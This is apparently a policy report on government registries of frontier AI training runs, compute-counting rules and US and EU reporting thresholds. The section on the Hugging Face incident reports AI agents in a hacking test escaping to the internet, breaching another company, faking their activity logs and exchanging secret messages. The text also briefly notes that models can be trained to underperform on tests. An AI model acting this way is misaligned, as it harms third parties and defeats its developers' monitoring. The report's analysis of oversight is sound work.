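# National registries of frontier AI training runs and compute use, and who should hold them

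## What a registry of training runs is for

A registry of frontier AI training runs is a record, kept by a government or a body acting for it, of who is building the most powerful AI models and how much computing power they use to train them. Governments have long kept registers of companies, pesticides, medical devices and nuclear materials. Registers of AI models are newer and contain less information. China, the European Union and the United States have each begun to collect some of this information, and a series of proposals since 2023 would have governments collect more.

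A training run is one continuous or linked process of computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. During a run, chips use a large body of text and other data to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a chip, and is a total rather than a speed. The largest runs pass 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer is a company that trains models above a legal compute threshold, which lawmakers sometimes combine with a test of revenue or spending.

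### What outsiders can still find out

Anyone could once estimate the training compute of a leading model with simple arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, training the usual kind of language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word fragment in the training data). A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The calculation needs two published numbers, and the biggest developers have mostly stopped publishing them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of openness and reported an average of 40, down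 from 58 the year before, with training compute among the most opaque topics. Some of that drop may come from the method, since the index team rewrote many of the indicators and scored a different set of companies. The change in method is a less likely explanation for AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, which disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025. Several companies had revealed such figures for the first time in 2024, when the index team asked them for reports, but companies can stop these voluntary disclosures the next year.

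The research organisation Epoch AI, whose database supplies Stanford's figures on models, estimates training compute when developers do not disclose it. Where it can, it multiplies the speed of the hardware by the time in use, or calculates the number of operations from the model's design and data. Otherwise, it makes a much rougher estimate by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the database had compute values for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023, and it does not include models that their developers never reveal.

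The evidence is weaker still for the closed models of 2026. Poleg's chart in *Frontier training compute* tracks the highest estimate in Epoch's database up to August 2026, but it names no models and comes with a warning that figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), dated 9 September, estimates the total computing capacity of five developers at the end of 2025 but gives no figure for any single model. Its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a standard Nvidia AI chip), and of the five, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity over time. As of September 2026, outsiders could at best hope to estimate the training compute of a closed model released that year within wide margins.

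### Three kinds of report, five jobs

People use the word "registry" loosely for three kinds of report. Registration identifies a developer or a model to a public body, and may include little more than a name, an address and a contact person. A training-run notification covers a single run, whether planned, under way or finished, that has crossed or will cross a compute threshold. A compute-use report covers a period of time and shows how a developer divided all its computing power among training, research, serving customers and other uses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a version of this report that an outside auditor would check.

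The difference matters because final training runs are a small part of what developers do with their chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. These figures cover one company in one year, so the 10% share may not hold elsewhere. A government notified only of final runs could also have misread the trend the next year. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development, including experiments, likely used more.

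Someone has to collect each report, collate it with the others, check it, publish whatever may be public, and enforce the duty to file. Suppose a company called Corvid plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, starting in March and lasting three months. Corvid sends its form to the commerce ministry, which collects the reports and forwards them to a statistics office. The office already has filings from four rivals, one of which reported in chip-hours. As the collating body, it converts all five filings to the same unit and stores them.

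Next an auditor checks Corvid's dates by calculating how long the run should have taken. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips need about 87 days to reach 3 × 10^26 operations, which fits the dates. If the form had given three weeks, the auditor would have had reason to question it. At the end of the year the office publishes one total for the five companies, without names. If Corvid had never filed, the matter would have gone to a regulator, a public body that can order, forbid or penalise what a developer does.

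Four bodies can share the work, or one agency can do all of it, and the choice determines who sees Corvid's name next to its number. The case for a collating body separate from the regulators starts from this question of access. Most writing on AI registries has assumed a simpler arrangement, a secure office inside a government department.

### How the proposals developed

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly objected that governments knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about these models. They wanted developers of models slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the registry in confidence. The model and the data would stay with the developer. A separate rule would enforce registration by making it unlawful to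 deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so that customers would ask for proof of registration. They contrasted this confidential registry with the draft EU AI Act, which would have put details of such models in a public database.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report details of current and upcoming training runs, including compute, only to government. They would share safety evaluations, incidents and near misses, and the measures they take against risks with government, independent experts, and other developers who contribute reports of their own. The paper acknowledges that the line between these two categories is blurry. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safety measure and a commercial asset, and the paper does not settle which category it belongs in.

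The fullest design is that of McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*. A developer would register:

- its own legal identity and contact details
- the model's size, general architecture and degree of openness
- the compute and the hardware that went into training
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the security measures that protect the model
- the results of any tests the developer had run
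- what the model does, and how the developer monitors it after release

The developer would submit the entry before public deployment and confirm or update it twice a year. Only approved people within government could read it, though the public could check whether a given model was registered. McKernon and colleagues would back this with fines tied to turnover, but like Hadfield and colleagues they rely mainly on customers, who would have to verify that the models they use are registered. McKernon and colleagues also want government to run the register itself, with little outsourcing, so that officials learn the subject. They cite the credit-rating firms before the 2008 crisis and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft as cautionary examples.

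The weak point is that registration is tied to deployment, so a model that a company trains and uses only in-house would never have to appear. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm before deployment, through theft or loss of control during testing, and they say that governments should in the long term examine models during development. They chose the later date because early filings are less reliable and developers train many versions that they never release.

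At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to share with governments what they could not make public. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) asked what that might mean in practice. His list includes the expected start and end of the run, the expected FLOP, the location and owner of the computing cluster, the expected capability of the model, the names of the teams that will test it, and how many weeks they will get. For each item, he leaves open whether the public or only the home government should see the answer.

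The consensus is narrower than four papers in three years may suggest. Hadfield is an author of three of them, and her two 2023 co-authors also worked on the 2024 registry design.

### What a government would do with the filings

The simplest use of a registry is to give advance warning. Belfield writes that governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. If they know the dates of a training run, a public testing institute can keep staff free for the week it ends, and a national cyber agency can help defend the cluster while it is under way. Schools and employment services could prepare too, though knowing the rough season would probably be enough for them. These uses all require notification before training, because an entry that arrives just before deployment gives testers almost no help in planning.

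Filings would also help governments set and revise thresholds. McKernon and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP as one trigger for registration because no model deployed before 2024 had reached it. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that threshold, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. A rule meant for a handful of models would then cover hundreds unless regulators raised the threshold. The eightfold gap between the scenarios reflects how little outsiders know about training runs, which a regulator with a register could count.

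After an incident, officials can use the register as a directory. An official who learns that a model has helped someone break into a hospital network needs to know which company is responsible for it, which version was running and whom to call at night. McKernon and colleagues propose that incident reports refer to register entries, and they expect national registers to make it easier to share warnings across borders. This use needs the least information of any, since registration alone provides most of it.

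Verifying a slowdown is the most demanding use of a registry. If governments ordered a pause in training above some level, or developers agreed to one, someone would have to check that developers complied. McKernon and colleagues mention pauses as an extreme measure and call a registry essential for spotting models that break the rules. That claim is too strong as it stands, because a company that trains in secret during a pause will not file a notification about it. Hadfield and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a register makes those who stay off it stand out, but someone first has to notice them. The location of clusters helps with that because satellites can detect large power connections and on-site turbines. Belfield adds that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training, though this argument holds only while serving customers does not require sites of that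 size. Compute-use reports also help, because an auditor can ask a developer that has stopped training what it is now using its chips for.

### The burden, and the spies

Against all this stands the objection that a register costs developers time and gives spies a single place to look.

Belfield's reply about the burden is partly persuasive. A company about to begin a frontier run already knows when and where it will take place and roughly how much compute it will use, and writing this down costs a tiny fraction of what the run costs. The reply is weaker for small firms, which cheaper compute may bring under the same duties, and for companies that revise their models constantly. McKernon and colleagues try to address constant revision by letting a developer register a family of models through its most capable members, with a full new entry when a version exceeds them by about 20%. They also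 thought the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 were too frequent. They acknowledge a burden on the state too, since an agency needs people who can read the filings.

Protecting a registry from spies is the harder half of the problem. McKernon and colleagues list information that could be hazardous to reveal, including the location of hardware, the identities of people with access to a model, the amount of compute and data used to train it, and the results of capability tests. The register they propose would hold several of these details for every developer in one place, along with descriptions of each company's security. Hadfield and colleagues would keep the models themselves out of the registry, so a thief who broke in could not steal one there, but might learn where to find one.

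How much this counts against a register depends on what it records. A directory of names and telephone numbers is hardly worth stealing. Cluster locations and run dates are worth more, but a government needs them to defend a run or check a pause. Belfield thinks the locations of the largest runs will become obvious anyway, which would make leaking them less harmful. This doesn't apply to security measures. For those, he would have companies state publicly only that their protection meets their commitments, and give the details only to their home government.

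## How training compute is counted and when a report is due

In the EU and the United States, a developer must report a training run that uses at least a certain number of operations. The developer calculates the run's total itself and can do so from the model's design or from the chips used.

### Two ways to count

The design method counts six operations per parameter for each training token, a rule of thumb that outsiders relied on while developers still published parameter and token counts. Two of the six come from the forward pass, in which the model processes a token and each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from the backward pass, which calculates how to change the model to reduce its error. For each parameter, the software calculates how the error depends on the parameter and how it depends on the signal that reached it, and each calculation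 takes one multiplication and one addition. A model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an outside study for the European Commission, found that the shortcut works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a fuller calculation that includes the work of relating each token to the rest of a long text. Counting the wrong parameters is a bigger danger. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so the calculation should include only the parameters active for each token. If a tenth of the parameters in the earlier example were active at a time, the run would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

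The chip method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed they achieve (utilisation) and by the running time in seconds. Corvid, the imaginary company whose dates the auditor checked, ran 100,000 chips for about three months. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second per chip, 40% utilisation and 90 days, its total is about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The manufacturer publishes the peak speed, and outsiders can often check the number of chips and the dates. Utilisation is less certain, because chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other calculations finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, which would put Corvid's total between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

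For 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose that developers file both results and that the geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together) be the legal figure. Filing both is the better part of the proposal. Suppose Corvid declared the trillion-parameter model above, with every parameter active, alongside its chip figures. The auditor would see a total of 1.2 × 10^26 from the model and 3.1 × 10^26 from the chips, and would ask what else the chips had been used for. A single averaged figure of 1.9 × 10^26 would hide the difference.

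The EU asks for less. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer choose its method, provided that it documents its assumptions and that the estimate is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%. If a developer reported the lower of two figures that differed by a factor of 1.4, and the higher one were right, the true figure would be 40% above its estimate and outside that margin. The choice of method does let developers keep some information secret, since the chip method does not require them to reveal the size of the model or of its training data.

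### The thresholds compared

The EU has the lowest of the main thresholds. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the duties on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

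American rules have settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, traces the figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set the first compute threshold in any government's rules. The newest federal text is the House bill *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law by the advocacy group ARI, keeps the same compute figure but uses a different financial test.

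| Rule | Compute trigger | Added test of the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | more than 10^25 FLOP | none | in force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | more than 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | none | revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | more than 10^26 | compute for the model cost more than $100 million | vetoed |
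| California SB 53 (2025) | more than 10^26 | yearly revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | in force |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | more than 10^26 | over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | more than 10^26 | over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | in committee |
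| ARI blueprint | at least 10^26 | at least $100 million spent on training in the past year | proposal |

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three with another federal draft, the Great American AI Act. It found that the draft's definitions largely matched those of the three, except that the draft added a revenue test even for the basic category of frontier developer. South Korea's decree implementing its AI Basic Act also uses the 10^26 threshold.

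A threshold lower than all of these determines only whether a model counts as general-purpose in the EU. Under the Commission's criterion, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions.

### What goes into the count

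A shared threshold is of little use if firms count different things. For example, a rival of Corvid's might use 7 × 10^25 FLOP for the main training run on text (pre-training) and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. It might use another 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, which is model-written text for the new model to learn from, and 3 × 10^25 on experiments that it abandons. Depending on which of these the rule counts, the total is 7, 8.5, 10.5 or 13.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the last two exceed the American threshold.

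Under the EU's rule for systemic-risk models, the total is 10.5 × 10^25. The European Commission tells developers to include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and its annex covers doubtful cases. For the separate 10^23 criterion, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts. The FRONTIER Act explicitly includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning but does not mention synthetic data, so the rival's total is 8.5 × 10^25 on a narrow reading and above the threshold on a broad one.

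Of the items to be counted, reinforcement learning has grown the most. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning on Llama 3 405B used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek put around 20% of the compute for its R1 model into training after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, most of the compute can go into producing the attempts that the model learns from. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning steps would have missed more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count both. They would also let developers leave small operations out of detailed tracking as long as these add up to less than 20% of the total. That allowance was sensible when fine-tuning used 1%, but it could now let a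 developer avoid itemising most of its reinforcement learning.

The European Commission and its outside experts disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The Commission counts it unless the data are publicly accessible, and it includes discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data because a developer can use the same data for several models and an auditor can hardly tell which model generated them. They admit, however, that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

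Erben and colleagues differ most from the Commission on how to count compute for models built from other models. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts, the Commission's rule adds up the compute used to train all the weights, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, 10^25 FLOP, because joining models usually adds less capability than training a single model with the same total compute. They accept that this might let a developer hide compute in many slightly smaller models, though they have seen no sign of it.

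Fine-tuning another firm's model also raises the question of whose compute it is. Under an indicative EU test, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. Because the test is relative, it can miss very large modifications of the largest models. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 10^26, so a firm could use 9 × 10^25 on its own version, nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, without becoming a provider under that test. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem because it counts the original run as well as later fine-tuning. Read literally, it would treat a small firm's cheap adaptation of a large open model as a frontier model, though the revenue and spending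 tests would spare the firm the duties of a large developer.

Failed experiments are not counted anywhere. The Commission excludes compute that contributes to a model only through what people learn from it, as well as safety tests and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one. The count therefore stays tied to a single model, and the rest is left to compute-use reports.

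A chip can do roughly twice as many operations a second at half the precision (half as many bits in each number), so anyone using the chip method has to take the peak speed for the format used in training. Corvid's chips at half the precision and the same utilisation would reach 6.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, which seems right because, according to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The American texts have the advantage of counting "integer or floating-point operations", while Article 51(2) mentions only floating-point ones, so a developer that trained largely in integer arithmetic could argue that it was under the European threshold.

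### When the clock starts

Corvid's cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so it passes 10^25 FLOP on the third day of the run and 10^26 on the twenty-ninth. If Corvid had to report when it crossed the threshold, the EU, which uses 10^25, would have almost the whole run as warning time, but an American agency using 10^26 would have only two months.

The EU deadline can fall even earlier. Under Article 52(1), a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. A company works out what 100,000 chips will produce before committing them for three months. Erben and colleagues suggest that, one to three weeks before pre-training begins, a developer can be sure its model will meet the threshold, though they infer this from the economics and the little that companies have published. At that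 stage the developer could report the planned duration, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic architecture, but almost nothing about risk, so they recommend a second filing after training and a third when the model is final.

The Commission's 30% margin allows for error in estimates made before training ends. A developer that plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP expects to stay under the threshold, but if the run used 30% more compute than planned, it would reach 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to notify during the run.

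The count can also cross the threshold after release. A model released at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP that then gets another 10^25 of reinforcement learning becomes a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act without any new pre-training run. Mishcon de Reya points out that in the EU, too, the assessment of systemic risk continues throughout a model's life. On the first day of each month, the American bill also tests a company's revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months, so a developer could become "large" between two runs.

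### Whether compute still tracks capability

Training compute is worth counting only if it indicates how capable a model is. The best-known evidence that it no longer does is GPT-5, which was more capable than GPT-4.5 even though Epoch AI estimated that its final training run used less compute.

A threshold fails, however, only if the stronger model falls below it while weaker ones stay above, and OpenAI has not published the figures that would show whether this happened at 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model would have to use much less compute to fall below it. GPT-5's development as a whole probably took more compute, so the pair is good evidence against judging a model by its final run but much weaker evidence that capable models now need little compute.

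Erben and colleagues report that, across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to predict the next word better. Compute predicts average scores across many tasks only weakly, and scores on a single task poorly. Researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more training compute. Small models improved this way still seem less flexible across subjects than large ones. Models can also perform better after release by working longer on each question, and no count of training compute includes that extra work.

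One answer is to move the threshold. There is a case for lowering it, because more efficient training puts a given capability within reach of smaller runs, but also for raising it, because the largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year and an agency can examine only so many models. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, review it twice a year and aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also consider setting it automatically at a tenth of the largest known run. The leading developers could then shift the threshold by choosing what to disclose, although compulsory filings would make that harder.

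The FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, with a review at least every two years. The power to raise them will matter, because at the recent rate the largest training run would grow 16- to 25-fold in two years. But if a company reached the frontier with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, only Congress could bring it under the Act. ARI does not specify a direction and would have the regulator adjust the threshold as compute becomes a worse guide.

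Another option is to base coverage on the company instead of the model. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, co-sponsor Scott Franklin argues that tying coverage to large research and development spending leaves smaller innovators alone. Spending also includes the experiments that a count of the final run leaves out. But in the bill, as in ARI's blueprint, a company must meet the financial test in addition to the compute test. The financial test can therefore only narrow coverage, and an efficient model below 10^26 remains uncovered. The revenue requirement also excludes a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing, because it would not be a "large" developer. A trigger based on spending alone would avoid both problems, but it would lead to arguments over which salaries and experiments to include.

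Capability tests are the most direct answer, and the EU already has a route for them. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. ARI wants the American regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capability. But test scores change with the wording of the questions, a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose, and the version tested may not be the version released. The bigger problem for a registry is that tests require a trained model, so they cannot trigger a notification before training. Planned compute and spending can, because those figures are available at that stage.

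Pistillo and colleagues would use the compute threshold as a filter to pick out models for a closer look, and it is not accurate enough to do much more than that. If an efficient model falls below the threshold, it stays off the register until someone tests it. If an ordinary model exceeds the threshold, its developer fills in an unnecessary form. These errors are tolerable when the threshold only determines who must file a report, but they would be much less so if it determined who may train a model.

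## What United States law makes developers report

California's law on frontier developers was the only one in force in the United States at the end of 2026, and it does not require companies to report how much compute they used. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These laws use compute to decide which companies they cover, but the companies' filings concern accidents, risk assessments and, in New York, ownership. A federal scheme that would have covered training runs themselves ended in January 2025, before it was fully in place.

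### The federal scheme that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies that were developing the largest models, or intended to, had to tell the government about their current and planned training. They also had to report who held each model's weights (its trained parameters), how the weights were protected, and the results of tests designed to make the model misbehave. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

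The Commerce Department began with a pilot survey. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a standing rule. Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau if its plans for the next six months included any training run or cluster above the thresholds. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer.

The notices were quarterly and each covered the following six months, so Corvid's March run would have appeared in two of them before it began, if the company had settled its plans by then. A cluster needed its own report if it had fast links between its machines and a peak speed of more than 10^20 operations a second. Corvid's 100,000 chips, at 10^15 operations a second each, reach exactly 10^20, so one more chip would have made the cluster reportable.

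Under the proposed rule, a notice would have shown that a run was to exceed 10^26 operations. The required answers did not include the run's exact total, but the bureau could have asked for it. Companies could request confidential treatment. The government could then publish their answers only if the president decided that withholding them was against the interest of national defence.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never issued the rule in final form. The scheme was easy to end because Congress had never voted for it. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order can impose duties on companies only by using powers that a law already grants. The Defense Production Act allowed the president to require these reports but did not oblige him to.

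### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to publish some information on their own websites and file other information with the state.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report gives a web address, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A "large" developer, one with enough revenue to meet the second test, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. The law prescribes no standards for the framework, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, so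 developers set their own. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to send that text to the state.

The filings go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

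Large developers also send the Office summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. They can cover models that never reach the market, and the register designed by McKernon and colleagues would have missed those models.

Developers do not have to register or give notice of training. Corvid would count as a frontier developer from the day it started a run it meant to take past the threshold, but it would have nothing to file that day. The Office therefore has no list of the companies that should be reporting. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to the local news site Mission Local. A register would not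 have settled that, but she could have used it to see which companies to ask.

Within the Office, only staff with a specific need to know may see the reports on internal use. The Office or the Attorney General may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The same clause covers employees' reports of danger but not the reports on internal use. All three kinds of report are exempt from public-records requests. Once a year, the Office must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, though with so few developers, removing names may not hide who was involved. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date.

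Only the Attorney General can sue under California's SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. A different office holds the reports, but the separation is weak because the law lets the Attorney General forward incident reports, which implies access to them, and does not forbid using them in a case. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking this fine.

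*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, because they know the most about the technology, and public bodies then check their claims. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on checking. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no inspectors or auditors. The few people who understand these filings also move between government and the companies. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one co-author has joined the Office and another has joined Anthropic.

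### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents, systems that work through many steps without supervision, used a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. KQED reported in July that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

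At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

SB 53's definition of an incident helps explain that answer. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. LawAI, which analyses AI law, ruled out all of these. The remaining category was a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI thought the breach might meet one or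 more of those conditions.

There is a reasonable case that it did. The agents faked parts of their own activity logs and left one another secret messages. OpenAI had told them to hack, but a hacking test is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer. It is harder to judge whether the condition of higher catastrophic risk was met, and careful lawyers could disagree. Snow gave the agency's reading of the law, which a court might not share.

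So the public learned about the incident from the companies. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A report under SB 53 would not have filled that gap, since the form has only four items, but it would have given the state the company's account within 15 days. California still had other powers, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced his own investigation.

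GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. GovAI recommends that American and European rules cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators look into the serious ones. OpenAI now also wants a stronger law, but one narrower than GovAI recommends. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the law OpenAI wants would cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. An escape that stayed inside the developer's own network would not be covered.

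Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack if the governor had not vetoed it. He was running for Congress at the time, but he has a point about the thresholds, because a rule that applies only after deaths or a billion dollars of damage gives the state very little early warning.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, after amendments added California's compute and revenue tests, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports it requires as identical to California's.

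The biggest addition is a register, which requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's identity and contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Developers share the cost of the scheme. They must renew the statement at least every two years and whenever ownership changes, as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) explains. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported in November 2026 that the state had opened the portal, with a deadline of 1 January 2027.

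The statement does not describe any model, training run or cluster. The state already knew about OpenAI and Anthropic, but a list of their owners is useful because private companies seldom publish one.

The filings go to a new office within the department, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large ones also file summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use. The department's guidance sets quarterly deadlines for these summaries, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT may pass reports to other authorities. It will also publish an annual report on the incidents, with its own observations and any changes to the law it recommends, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

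DIGIT also enforces some of the provisions, and New York's Attorney General enforces others, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because DIGIT both collects the reports and does some of the enforcement, its staff can act on a worrying report without asking another agency for access. But a company reporting its own failure has only three days to write the account and must send it to an office that may punish it, so its lawyers will probably keep the first version short.

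The faster deadline would have mattered in the Hugging Face case only if the incident qualified as reportable. New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the same argument could arise there.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. The audits make Illinois the strictest of the three states on checking compliance, because an auditor who can look through a company's records learns far more than an official who reads a one-page form.

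### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would replace much of this with a federal system. It was still before two House committees in September 2026, according to LegiScan.

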